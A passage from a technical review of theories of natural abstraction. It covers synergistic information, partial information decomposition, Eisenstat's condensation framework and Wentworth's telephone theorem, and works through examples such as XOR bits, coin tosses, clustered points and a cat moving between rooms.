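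No separate variable holds exactly those 0.67 bits, because a variable that distinguishes dolls from cars must also take some value for books. Its values for dolls and cars can't both match its value for books, so at least one of them reveals that the product is a toy, which is information the procedure was supposed to have removed. Everyday categories often branch unevenly like this (only some products have a scale or a number of doors), so real factors would often overlap or make sense only relative to the factors above them.

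The stated goal also fails to favour a hierarchy on its own. Ruthenis asks for functions q of the observables that together lose no information and minimise the sum of their entropies, Σ H(q). The ten factors reach this minimum, but so does a single variable that copies all six people. The preference for a hierarchy comes from the rule that ties each variable to a subset.

### Why no atom reveals the dog

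Shared information is not enough to define a whole made of parts, since an observer can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog. A head, a paw or a strand of DNA is enough, but none of these is essential, because another will do if one is missing. Requiring a sufficiently large sample of atoms doesn't work either, because a few atoms in the right order along a strand of DNA carry far more information about the dog than the same number scattered around its body.

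Ruthenis therefore adds synergistic information, which a set of variables carries jointly but no smaller subset of them carries. The simplest case is the exclusive or (XOR) of two fair coin tosses, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The two tosses together determine the XOR, but either toss alone gives no information about it. In the revised procedure, an agent computes the synergistic variable of every subset, adds these variables to the original observables, and then extracts the shared information as before.

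On this account, the shape of the skull, the sequence of the DNA and the sound of the bark each depend jointly on many smaller things, and "dog" is the natural latent over these features. This works only if the observer already knows that the thing is an ordinary animal, because a statue can have a dog's head without a dog's heart. Knowing that it is an ordinary animal makes its parts dependent on each other, so the observer can infer the paws from the head. Similarly, two coin tosses are independent, but someone who learns that their XOR is 0 can work out either from the other.

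Some of Ruthenis's examples don't strictly meet the formal definition. In one, eight adjacent cells are on in a grid of 10,000, and the shape they make is supposed to be the synergistic variable. A single cell gives almost no information about the shape. But an observer who can see all the cells except one will see the whole shape 99.92 per cent of the time, so a smaller subset carries nearly all the information that only the full set should carry. XOR is unusual because hiding one input makes the output impossible to infer, whereas most wholes, such as dogs, can still be recognized with a part hidden.

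Ruthenis has a partial answer, based on secret-sharing schemes in which any k of n people can recover a password but any k − 1 learn nothing. Every group of k then has the same synergistic variable, and the later search for shared information merges the copies. Identifying a dog might work similarly, since a dog with three legs is still a dog. Many sets of features would be sufficient, and no single feature would be essential. He admits this is clunky.

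### A ladder to the bottom

The DNA is also made of parts, so the question of what unites a dog's atoms applies to the DNA as well. Ruthenis conjectures that every natural latent is a function of the synergistic variable over the parts of each observable. He argues informally that a part that contributed nothing, such as a rock lying beside one dog, would drop out when the agent compared many dogs. If those parts always had a natural latent of their own, their parts would too, and every level would depend on a lower one. Ruthenis does not assert that the parts always have one, but he finds it hard to think of a counterexample.

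Encryption supplies a counterexample. Suppose two letters carry the same yes-or-no message. Each letter contains its own random bit, used as a key, and the XOR of that key with the message. Either letter reveals the message, and the letters are independent given the message, so the message is a natural latent over them. Within a letter, though, the key and the scrambled bit are independent fair bits, so their only natural latent is empty and the ladder ends one step down. Someone who knows the message can work out either bit from the other, but the two bits then share only the random key, which is hardly a lower level of the message. Biology may contain few such cases, and the ladder may still describe dogs well, but it doesn't follow from the definitions.

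### Three bits for two

The added variables also undermine the compression that motivated the procedure. For example, if the agent adds z, the XOR of two independent fair bits x and y, then any two of the three variables are independent. No pair shares information, so the procedure removes nothing, and the agent uses three bits to describe two bits of entropy. Ruthenis lists this problem as unsolved. He suggests that the agent is also learning the system's laws, which are uncertain too, so the total to be described may be larger than the entropy of x and y. He adds that this idea may be confused.

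The excess grows quickly. Ten independent coin tosses have 1,013 subsets with at least two members, and each subset contributes a bit that is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of heads. These bits and the original tosses are all pairwise independent, so the procedure keeps them all and uses 1,023 bits to describe ten bits of entropy. Unknown laws can't account for the difference, because specifying that the tosses are fair and independent takes very few bits. The procedure needs a way to distinguish useful joint properties from arbitrary ones. It is also impractical as stated, as Ruthenis notes, because a hundred observables have about 10³⁰ subsets.

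An agent could drop one of x, y and z. But the three are symmetrical, so Alice might keep x and y while Bob keeps x and z. Both descriptions are complete and equally short, but Alice's y gives no information about Bob's z. Two agents could therefore compress perfectly and still choose different concepts.

A commenter suggested two other solutions. An agent could ignore synergy and build the whole hierarchy from shared information, as condensation does, accepting approximate results where joint effects matter. Ruthenis replied that synergy seems too large a feature of reality to ignore. Alternatively, the model could record that x and y cause z, after which encoding z takes no further bits. Ruthenis called this inelegant but workable. It tells the agent which variable to treat as derived, provided the agent knows the direction of causation, which it can't infer from the probabilities of x,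 y and z alone.

### The same excess in information theory

Ruthenis noticed that the procedure closely resembles partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). It takes a target variable T and some sources and divides the information about T according to which sources can supply it. With two sources there are four pieces: redundant information, which either source supplies; the unique information of each source; and synergistic information, which requires both. They satisfy

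I(S₁, S₂; T) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn,
I(S₁; T) = Red + Un₁,
I(S₂; T) = Red + Un₂.

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so the theory needs a separate definition of redundancy. The shortfall grows with more sources. Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, counts eighteen unknown pieces and only seven equations for three sources. Researchers have proposed many definitions of redundancy but agreed on none.

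Earlier measures of joint information could be negative, so Williams and Beer wanted to split the information into pieces whose amounts never are. They arranged the pieces in a lattice, a kind of partial order, with labels such as "available from S₁ alone, and also from S₂ and S₃ together". The theory assigns each piece an amount but doesn't construct a variable containing that information. Ruthenis thought this was why the amounts can add up to the total with no trouble. He expected each piece to match one of his factors in a world with exact abstractions.

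*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses the same three bits to prove that three requirements conflict: Williams and Beer's basic axioms for redundancy, the requirement that no piece is negative, and the identity axiom. The identity axiom applies when the target is just the two sources taken together. It requires their redundant information to equal their mutual information, so independent sources have no redundant information.

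Let the target be x, y and z together. Any two of them determine the third, so by the identity axiom no pair has redundant information about the target. But x is available both from x alone and from y and z together, which gives a piece of one bit, and the same is true of y and of z. These three pieces total three bits, but the target contains only two, so another piece has to be −1 bit or less. The same surplus bit appears in Ruthenis's procedure.

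Williams and Beer's definition keeps every piece non-negative by violating the identity axiom. For two independent coin tosses, it gives one bit of redundant information about the pair. Other definitions allow negative pieces. Neither approach works for building concepts, because no non-constant variable can be computed from each of two independent tosses separately, and no variable has negative entropy.

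In the comments, Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics, pointed to a "recent impossibility result" that seemed to rule out a general decomposition without negative pieces. He most likely meant *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025), published a month earlier. Lyu, Clark and Raviv review the three-bit counterexample and prove that with more than three sources, no decomposition based on the lattice is consistent for all subsets. Their conditions include a version of the identity axiom, so the theorem does not apply to Williams and Beer's original measure. They then define unique and synergistic information directly, without the lattice. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) keeps a decomposition for the three-variable case by changing the rule for adding up the pieces.

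Giving up the identity axiom would not remove every conflict. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that no decomposition can have all three of these properties of ordinary information: pieces are non-negative, relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing, and information about a two-part target equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second part given the first. They also strengthen the 2014 theorem by showing that it needs the identity axiom only for independent sources and holds for three or more sources.

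Natural latents reappeared above when the observer held some factors fixed, and Gutknecht's result affects that step. To decompose what the remaining sources add, the observer can either regroup the pieces of the original decomposition or start again with probabilities conditioned on the known sources. Gutknecht proves that for three or more sources, the two methods can't always agree if every piece is non-negative. The methods do agree for the six residents, because their factors are separate bits. In general, though, an agent that has built its order of concepts may have to rebuild part of it when it learns something.

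Daniel C thought decomposing entropy, which needs no separate target, might be more tractable. This may help with other problems, but Rauh and colleagues' target is already the whole system, so a decomposition of the system's entropy has to account for the same three bits.

### Redundancy over collections of parts

Daniel C proposed doing without separate synergistic variables by having an agent ask which subsets of observables determine a latent, rather than whether each observable does. "Dog" is then redundant over every set of atoms sufficient to identify a dog. The ordinary and weak redundancy conditions are both special cases of this approach. The subsets may overlap, so a latent might be determined by X₁ and X₂ together, or by X₂ and X₃ together, but not by X₂ alone. A good latent has many sufficient subsets, each as small as possible.

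This resolves the example of the ten coin tosses. Only the full set of ten tosses determines whether the total number of heads is odd, so that fact is not redundant and the agent has no reason to record it. But if x, y and z are all observables, each can be obtained in two ways, and the agent again has three bits for two bits of information.

Mediation is harder to satisfy. If two sets of atoms overlap, they remain dependent even given that the animal is a dog, because both include the exact positions of the shared atoms. The agent has to test mediation on sets that don't overlap, or add latents for the details that overlapping sets share. Ruthenis replied that the definition felt more correct than his own, and proposed then factoring out whatever the resulting latents have in common, so that the coarse ones don't repeat details from the fine ones.

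### When the variables move

So far every concept has had a fixed set of observables. If Ben resigns and Finn takes his job, C moves from Ben to Finn. An agent that compared many days from before and after the change would no longer find C in every member of the original group.

Ruthenis's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a small pattern that reappears a little further along the diagonal every few steps. It is clearly an object, but no fixed set of cells contains it. The same difficulty arises with a newspaper's front page, which describes different events each day, and with the cells of the eye, which respond to different objects when the head turns.

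Using snapshots of the whole grid as the observables solves the simplest case, where a lone glider crosses an empty grid. Any snapshot with a known time determines all the others, so the glider's path is a natural latent over the snapshots. In a crowded grid, though, this method gives the path of everything at once and doesn't separate the glider from its surroundings. A commenter suggested first marking the cells that change over a thousand steps, which at least isolates the glider's trail. Daniel C suggested using variables that control how other variables relate to each other. For example, an agent that knows the glider's position knows which cells to read to find the glider's shape.

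The problem also affects what an agent can learn about one level from another. A device that adds two-bit numbers can be made of transistors, computer functions or streams of water, so knowing that something is an adder gives almost no information about the laws its parts obey. The agent must therefore learn the translation between levels separately. Once it knows which states of the parts represent which numbers, the adder's output does constrain those states. Until then, Ruthenis argues, the high level is compatible with endlessly many low levels.

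Ruthenis hopes that experience of which concepts occur together will narrow these down. For example, a democracy is probably made of agents with partly shared aims, even though star systems throwing asteroids at one another could in principle implement one. An agent with such expectations could try different ways of looking at new data until it recognised something familiar. Ruthenis calls this ability "truesight" but has not formalised it.

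Truesight requires a stock of known concepts, and learning a concept requires many samples already recognised as samples of the same thing. Ruthenis's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (September 2025) calls finding these samples "dataset-assembly", and the agenda describes this task as almost untouched. Daniel C thought an agent might avoid it by looking for what many hypotheses about the world have in common, without fixing the variables in advance. Water, for example, is the same concept before and after someone learns that it is H₂O, although the two hypotheses make different predictions. Ruthenis doubted that comparing detailed hypotheses would yield sound concepts, and expected an agent to start from a general hypothesis and fill in the details.

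## Condensation: many latent variables at once

Ruthenis's procedure has problems when it subtracts what larger sets of observables already hold. Condensation, which Sam Eisenstat introduced in *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), also has one latent per set of observables but subtracts nothing. Eisenstat scores an arrangement of latents by how much an agent has to read to answer questions about the observables. A good arrangement scores low for every possible combination of questions.

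### Notebooks with tags

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, no matter how much is stored. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics each had a self-contained notebook, a visitor who asked about both would get the chapter on differential equations twice. Moving that chapter to a separate notebook with both tags avoids the repetition. A single notebook for everything would avoid it too, but the clerk would have to fetch all of it for even the smallest question.

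In the mathematical version, the questions are about observables and the notebooks are latents. Every non-empty set A of observables has a latent Y(A), which contributes to the observables in A and to no others. Most of these latents are usually constant. Together, the latents that contribute to an observable must determine it. To answer a question about a set B, the agent reads every latent whose set overlaps B, and the conditioned score is

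S(B) = Σ H(Y(A) | all latents whose sets strictly contain A),

where the sum runs over every A that overlaps B. The entropies are conditional because any set that contains A also overlaps B. An agent that reads Y(A) therefore reads everything above it as well, just as a book on fluid mechanics can assume that the reader has the one on differential equations.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen independently from that topic's two options (cat or dog, hammer or saw). This makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table compares three of Kirchner's arrangements with a single latent that holds all four bits.

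| Arrangement | Any one word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored whole | 2 bits | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one latent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Entropy (the minimum) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only one arrangement reaches the minimum for every question. Storing the words whole makes the agent read more than it needs for large questions, and using a single latent does the same for small ones. If the topic is stored under words 2 and 3 only, word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, and the agent reads both copies whenever a question covers word 1 and another word.

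### Perfect condensation

The score for B can't be lower than the entropy H(B), because the latents that the agent reads determine the observables in B. If R is the collection of latents read, the excess splits into two parts:

S(B) − H(B) = [S(B) − H(R)] + H(R | B).

Both terms are nonnegative. The bracket measures how much the latents depend on each other beyond what the latents above them explain. The other term is the uncertainty that remains about the latents after seeing the observables in B.

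Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect when the excess is zero for every B. His Theorem 5.10 shows that a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions. First, any single observable in A must determine Y(A), which is redundancy applied to one set at a time. Second, the latents must form a Bayes net in which the parents of each latent are the ones with strictly larger sets. This second condition serves the same function as mediation, because it allows two latents to be related only through latents that lie above both.

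The conditional entropies also handle the example of the three shop assistants, because condensation doesn't need a separate variable for what the first two know beyond what the third knows. The latent for all three assistants is whether the product is a toy, and the latent for the first two is the product itself. Someone who has already read the toy latent needs only 0.67 more bits to learn the product, so answering each question takes exactly as many bits as its entropy.

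### What two agents must share

Y↑(A) denotes Y(A) together with every latent above it. If two agents, Alice and Bob, have perfect condensations Y and Z of the same observables, then Y↑(A) and Z↑(A) determine each other for every set A (Theorem 5.15).

The argument resembles the one for natural latents. Let A contain X₁, X₂ and X₃. X₁ alone determines Alice's Y↑(A), and Bob's latents for X₁ determine X₁, so they also determine Y↑(A). The same is true of his latents for X₂. These two sets of latents are independent given the latents they share, so the shared latents must determine anything that each set determines on its own. Repeating this step with X₃ leaves only the latents that contribute to all three observables, which together are Z↑(A), so Z↑(A) determines Y↑(A). Swapping Alice and Bob shows that Y↑(A) also determines Z↑(A).

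Two people's individual latents need not agree. In the piston example, t is the bit common to all four chunks of gas, and g is the extra bit common to the two chunks on the left. Alice might store g for the left side, while Bob stores a bit that is 1 when g and t differ. Both arrangements are perfect, yet Alice's bit gives no information about Bob's. The concept they share is the complete state of the left side, t and g together.

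### Family and school

The piston example condenses perfectly into t for all four chunks, g for the left pair, h for the right pair and a private bit for each chunk. These sets of chunks are nested, so the latents form levels. Answering a question about all four chunks takes seven bits, which is the joint entropy.

The four children from two homes also condense perfectly, into the same variables that Ruthenis's procedure finds: a and b for the families, u for the school, and the private bits v and w. These variables total five bits, which again equals the joint entropy. The school's set, {X₁, X₃}, overlaps both families' sets, so the result is again a partial order rather than a ladder.

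An agent that prefers to think about whole families can treat each pair of siblings as a single observable by changing the tags. The school now contributes to both families and becomes the top latent, while a and v become private to the first family. Changing the tags this way always turns a perfect condensation of the original observables into a perfect condensation of the groups. By the agreement theorem, any other perfect condensation of the groups must match this one, so summarising in two steps gives the same result as summarising in one.

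However, the order of the concepts depends on how the agent groups the children. If it puts the two schoolmates in one group and the other two children in another, a and b contribute to both groups and u contributes to only one, so the school is now below the family instead of above it.

Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and is more interested in what agents have in common than in a universally correct description. But in the perfect case, condensation still has only one correct answer for a given choice of observables, up to the kind of recoding in the piston example. A different choice of observables can lead to a different answer.

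### Natural latents inside a condensation

For every set C of two or more observables, a perfect condensation contains a weak natural latent, made up of all the latents that contribute to at least two members of C. Given these shared latents, everything else about each member comes from latents that contribute to no other member of C. Those remaining latents are independent of one another, so mediation holds. The shared latents can still be determined when any one member is left out, because each also contributes to another member. For the four children, the weak natural latent is (a, b, u).

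Each member of C must determine an ordinary natural latent on its own, so the natural latent can include only the latents that contribute to every member. These mediate between the members only if C has no finer structure, meaning that the latents shared by some members but not others add nothing. The left pair of gas chunks therefore has a natural latent, but all four chunks together do not, because g and h are finer structure within them. When the finer structure holds only a fraction of a bit, the latents common to all of C are still an approximate natural latent, with an error that depends on that fraction and on the excess in the scores.

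Two observables can't have any finer shared structure, so in a perfect condensation every pair has an exact natural latent. Even two tosses of a coin with unknown bias don't meet Wentworth and Lorell's condition for an exact natural latent to exist, so they have no perfect condensation.

One can also turn a natural latent Λ into a condensation by assigning Λ to the full set of observables, storing a complete copy of each observable as its own private latent, and leaving every other latent empty. The excess for any question is then at most the redundancy error plus the mediation error. No set of observables is larger than the full set, so in the exact case the agreement theorem reduces to the earlier result that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other.

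### Where every arrangement costs extra

The fair bits x and y and their XOR, z, can't condense perfectly either. No two of them share any information, so each needs a private latent, and the agent must read three bits to answer a question about all three, although their joint entropy is two bits. The agent could instead store only x and y and add a tag for z to both. It would then read two bits to answer the full question, but it would also have to read two bits instead of one to answer a question about z alone.

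No other arrangement avoids the problem. Demski traces it to interaction information, which for three variables is the information two of them share minus what they share once the third is known. In a perfect condensation of three observables, interaction information equals the entropy of the latent common to all of them, so it can't be negative. For x, y and z it is −1 bit, so the excess on the four questions "x", "y", "z" and "all three" always adds up to at least one bit.

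Condensation avoids the explosion in Ruthenis's procedure, where ten coin tosses led to 1,023 variables. Eisenstat doesn't add joint properties to the list of observables, so ten independent tosses take ten bits to encode. The problem returns only if someone treats a joint property as an observable.

When a perfect arrangement exists, the same latents are best for all questions. Otherwise, the best latents can depend heavily on which questions are common. Suppose a coin has a bias of either 30 or 70 per cent heads, and the two are equally likely. Storing the bias takes one bit, after which each toss takes 0.88 bits instead of one, so an agent reads less only for questions about nine or more tosses. An agent that usually asks about single tosses does better without the bias, so two agents that make the same predictions may have good reason to keep different concepts.

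Demski also finds the assumptions about retrieval artificial. If visitors asked one question at a time, each answer could have its own notebook, and there would be no reason to share information between answers. Penalizing storage as well as retrieval would make sharing useful again, and Demski suggests studying the trade-off between the two. That seems closer to an embedded agent's situation. Condensation also ignores the computation needed to work out an answer from the notebooks.

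### Thirty-six points on a plane

Most data will condense only approximately. One example is a set of 36 points on a plane, in four clusters of nine. The clusters form two groups of two, and the centres within each group are fairly close together. In each sample, all the clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. The shape and all the positions vary between samples, but the agent always knows which points belong to which cluster.

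An agent could predict each point from all the earlier ones. The random part of the first point then affects every later point, so answering a question about the last point requires reading the random parts of all the points. If a neural network instead turns one random vector into all 36 points, every question requires reading the whole vector. A much better arrangement has one latent for the shape (all 36 points), two for the group centres (18 points each), four for the cluster centres (nine points each) and a private latent for each point's scatter. The agent can then reconstruct any point by reading only four latents.

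The sets are nested, as in a textbook hierarchy, but the scores aren't perfect. A single point shows roughly where its cluster is but almost nothing about the cluster's shape. If the three shapes are equally likely, the shape alone adds nearly 1.6 bits of excess to a question about one point. The excess shrinks for larger questions, because more points give a better estimate of each latent.

### Agreement with errors

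Theorem 6.8, which Eisenstat calls the objectivity theorem, covers imperfect condensations. It allows a choice of several sets of observables, S₁ to Sₖ, and states that

H(Z(A) | the Y latents that overlap every Sⱼ) ≤ Σ H(Z(A) | Sⱼ) + dependence terms.

Each dependence term measures how far two collections of Alice's latents are from being independent given the latents they share. Combining the sets takes k − 1 steps, and each step has one such term. The proof repeatedly applies the same inequality that bounds a redundant latent by a mediator.

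Each set should be large enough to reveal Z(A), but few of Alice's latents should overlap all the sets. For the shape of the clusters, S₁ can be the first group of 18 points and S₂ the second. The only one of Alice's latents that overlaps both is her shape latent, so it determines Bob's shape latent, apart from one dependence term and the uncertainty that remains given 18 points. For the centre of a single cluster, S₁ can be five of its points and S₂ the other four. The latents that overlap both sets are the cluster centre, the group centre and the shape, which together locate the cluster.

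This improves on a stack of natural latents, where the bound on disagreement more than doubled at each level and reached 18.9 bits at the sixth. Suppose again that the observables form six levels with errors of 0.1 bits each, so that either half of the observables leaves at most 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the top latent. If only the top latent spans both halves and the dependence term is 0.1 bits, the bound is 1.3 bits. The errors don't compound in the same way because the theorem compares each latent directly with the observables. But the theorem assumes near-independence across the whole collection of latents, which checking one level at a time doesn't guarantee. A tangled arrangement may also need many sets to exclude the unwanted latents, and each set adds to the bound.

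The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a good condensation, and 36 observables have about 69 billion non-empty subsets. Kirchner, who knew of no earlier attempt to compute the score, tested it on artificial data with eight positions and seven yes-or-no concepts in a binary tree. One concept applied to all eight positions, two applied to four positions each, and four applied to an adjacent pair each. A sparse autoencoder, a method that learns many features, only a few of which are active at once, achieved 86 per cent of the saving available from the true concepts.

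On random 12-token windows of web text, no method saved more than about a tenth of a bit. Kirchner attributes this to using positions in the window as the observables. The seventh word of one random passage has little in common with the seventh word of another. Kirchner didn't test the theory's main claim, that two condensations with good scores agree.

### Inclusion is not the same as part and whole

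In a perfect condensation, one latent is above another if it contributes to all of the other's observables and more. Demski calls a notebook with more tags "higher-level", but the example of differential equations shows that this isn't the relation of whole to part. Fluid mechanics relies on differential equations as background rather than being a piece of them.

*Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) treats the tags as a record of relevance and compares them to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find out which books to fetch. On this reading, the temperature of a room can be above the position of a table because it affects more of what an observer might measure there, even though the table is not part of the temperature.

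Jeremy Gillen gives a different case in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*. The observables are the pixels of an image of two red squares on a black background. A good condensation has one string of text for the idea of a red square, one for each particular square, and a top string for the background colour and how everything fits together. The idea of a red square contributes to the pixels of both squares, so its string is above the strings for the particular squares, as a kind is above its instances. But the tags alone don't distinguish a kind from a whole, because if the two squares were the wheels of one cart, the cart's position would contribute to exactly the same pixels.

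Sometimes inclusion and parthood coincide. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a scene with a tree, where the observables are the colours of many points. One latent gives the tree's approximate position and orientation, and others give the details of its branches. The tree affects all the points that a branch affects, plus many more, so the whole is above its part.

Other wholes have no corresponding latent. The total weight of a lorry's load depends on every crate, but if the crates' weights are independent, they share no information for a higher-level latent to store. A driver still needs the total to know whether a bridge will hold. Coarse variables like this one, which have to be calculated from many parts jointly, are common in science, and condensation doesn't produce them unless they happen to coincide with some shared information.

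### A coin toss can't take less than a bit

An algorithmic version of condensation uses strings of text in place of random variables and string lengths in place of entropies. This is more realistic for an agent that has to store its concepts somewhere, but it handles small observables poorly. Even if a coin lands heads 99.999 per cent of the time, writing down one toss takes a whole bit, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record of that toss.

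Gillen's example is a long string of random bits, 70 per cent of them ones. They take about 0.88 bits each when compressed together but at least one bit each when stored separately, so knowing the 70 per cent figure saves no space if they are stored separately. The agent can save space by storing the bits in blocks of 100, but it then has to read about 88 bits to answer a question about one. The blocks would look like a level of description between single bits and the whole string, although they correspond to nothing in the process that generated the data.

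Demski considers making each observable a batch of several tosses, but regards this as a blemish on the theory. The alternative is to count a symbol for an event with probability p as −log₂ p bits, so that a nearly certain toss would add almost nothing to the total. Demski hasn't worked out the details. Gillen mentions a similar approach from Eisenstat, in which the top string assigns probabilities to the other strings, and each of those strings counts according to its probability instead of its length.

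### Almost perfect condensation

Perfect condensation requires each observable, on its own, to determine every latent that contributes to it, which is rarely true of real concepts. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat defines an almost perfect condensation by three weaker conditions. First, there must not be too many latents. Second, any sufficiently large sample of the observables in A must nearly determine the latent Y(A). Third, if two collections of latents each include everything above their members, they must be nearly independent given the latents they share.

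He illustrates this with biased dice drawn from a bag. Each observable can be the sum of two rolls from different dice, and each die contributes to many sums. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums together reveal the biases well. Because every sum includes rolls from two dice, the sets of sums associated with each die overlap without nesting. The example therefore has many well-defined concepts but no hierarchy.

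It also shows how the new conditions differ from low scores. A question about one sum requires reading two biases that the sum barely reveals, so the question's excess is large even when the condensation is almost perfect. Conversely, a small excess on every question guarantees that samples nearly determine the latents and that the latents are nearly independent in the required way.

How well two agents agree depends on whether their latents are easy to tell apart. Eisenstat calls a condensation well-separated if, for any two latents, at least one contributes to more than a set number of observables that the other doesn't affect, with an exception for private latents. If Alice's and Bob's condensations are both almost perfect and well-separated, their latents should match one to one. If only Bob's is well-separated, Alice's latents should fall into clumps, each matching one of his. If neither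 is well-separated, each of Alice's latents should still be determined by a small number of Bob's, and vice versa.

Eisenstat describes these results informally there, and says such theorems can be proved but he wants better examples of where they apply. In his September talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) announces a proof that two sets of latents match approximately under "some natural information-theoretic hypotheses".

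Counting observables is a crude way to measure how much a sample reveals. An observer learns less about a tree's outline from a hundred points on one twig than from a hundred points spread over its crown. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a rule suited to the data, for example that every point of the tree must be close to some point in the sample. He would like the rule to be approximately unique, because otherwise two agents could choose different rules and end up with different concepts.

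Another difficulty is that the definition works best when the tree is much larger than the branch. The branch's details stay out of the tree latent only if an observer can work out the tree's overall shape from points that avoid the branch. This is easy when the branch is a twig, but if it makes up a third of the crown, the remaining points leave the overall shape uncertain and the two latents are no longer cleanly separate.

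## Levels that depend on a gap between scales

A tree and its branches form two clearly separate levels only if the tree is much larger than any one branch. An early theorem of Wentworth's covers the extreme case: the information about an object that remains available infinitely far away from it. Most of the debate about the theorem concerns intermediate distances, where all the familiar levels are.

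### Messages passed down a line

Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, models the world as the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version that the nth player hears. Each player hears only the previous player, so Mₙ₊₁ can't contain any information about M₀ that Mₙ lacks. The number of bits that Mₙ gives about M₀, I(M₀; Mₙ), therefore never rises as n increases. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches some limit, and once it is close to that limit, each further player loses almost nothing. In the long run, information either passes from player to player almost perfectly or disappears.

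Two successive versions contain exactly the same information about M₀ only if a function of one always equals a function of the other, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), and these functions capture everything that either version reveals about M₀. In the game, the function might be the length of the message, if every player got the length right but garbled the words. For a sealed box of gas, where the versions are successive snapshots of all the molecules, the function gives the energy and the other quantities that collisions can't change. An exact natural latent requires the same kind of equality between functions of its observables.

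The constraint doesn't have to hold exactly at any stage, as long as the errors shrink quickly enough. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, each with a random error of about a centimetre, and throws the original away. The person then repeats this with each new piece, which gives 2ⁿ pieces after n rounds. The errors partly cancel in the average length, whose typical error after n rounds is σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), where σ is the error of a single cut. Because the average's typical error never exceeds a centimetre, some information about the original length survives forever, even though the average changes every round.

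### What the limit leaves out

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out a formal proof of the theorem but questioned its relevance. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away. In another galaxy, noise has wiped out information about that speed, and at the heat death of the universe nothing about the gear will matter. The limit therefore excludes the gear's speed and nearly every other concept people use. Chan and colleagues would rather know whether the world has clearly separate scales or whether its levels change gradually from one to the next.

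They also doubt that the theorem guarantees a useful summary. In the appendix to their review, they point out that fₙ(Mₙ) is simply P(M₀ | Mₙ), the probability of each possible original given the nth version. The theorem then means only that these probabilities eventually stop changing. It doesn't require the summary to be small, since a line of players who pass on every word also satisfies it. Wentworth had once called it "basically proven" that a much smaller summary captures whatever matters far away, but in his reply to the review, he agreed that he had been overexcited and claimed too much.

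The theorem also has no unit of distance. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth pictured the players as nested spheres around an object, and Filan remarked that the spheres could be packed closely or loosely. Wentworth agreed and said that the theorem only concerns what happens in the limit. The order of the spheres doesn't show roughly where one summary stops being useful and another becomes useful, which someone looking for levels needs to know.

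Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, raised a related objection in 2023, mainly against a later version of the theorem. In that version, someone repeatedly redraws one variable at a time, given all the others, and looks for whatever never changes. The result holds only for infinitely many variables, and Soares could not find a sensible finite version whose limit it was. He complained that it couldn't explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. He also guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would include many other things, and that a mind's architecture and training would determine which of them it used.

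Wentworth accepted the point about finite cases. He wrote that he had kept his proofs informal because he didn't yet know the right way to handle approximations and saw no use in formalising the wrong one. One reviewer replied that turning the ideas into substantial finite statements would probably be most of the work, and Wentworth conceded that it had already been harder than he expected.

Wentworth and the reviewer disagreed more about the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side, left or right, their positions share one bit of information. But the pair can also be described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and those two numbers may share none. Wentworth replied that influence travels locally, which strongly favours dividing the world into neighbouring patches over mixing variables from distant places. The reviewer was unconvinced because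 physicists routinely describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass. The disagreement matters for levels because higher levels are made of variables like the centre of mass.

The later theorems about natural latents do hold for finitely many observables, with errors measured in bits. But in their gas example, Wentworth and Lorell specify that the chunks are "macroscopically separated". So whoever chooses the observables supplies the distance that the telephone theorem does not provide.

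### A cat in a house with two floors

Lang raised his own objection in a comment on Wentworth's original post. The theorem concerns predictions of one fixed thing, M₀, from further and further away. But someone looking at a nearby object wants to know what to remember about it in order to predict many distant things.

The best summary of M₀ for predicting Mₙ is the probability distribution P(Mₙ | M₀). Since M₀ affects Mₙ₊₁ only through Mₙ, anyone who knows this distribution can compute P(Mₙ₊₁ | M₀) from it. The exact summaries therefore nest at every stage, but they may never get any smaller.

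Imagine a cat in a house with two floors of eight rooms each. Every minute, the cat stays where it is with probability 0.5, goes to a random room on the same floor with probability 0.499, and goes to a random room on the other floor with probability 0.001. Its position takes four bits to describe, one for the floor and three for the room. The table shows how much information one sighting gives about the cat's position some minutes later.

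| Minutes later | Bits about the floor | Further bits about the room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.86 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.56 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

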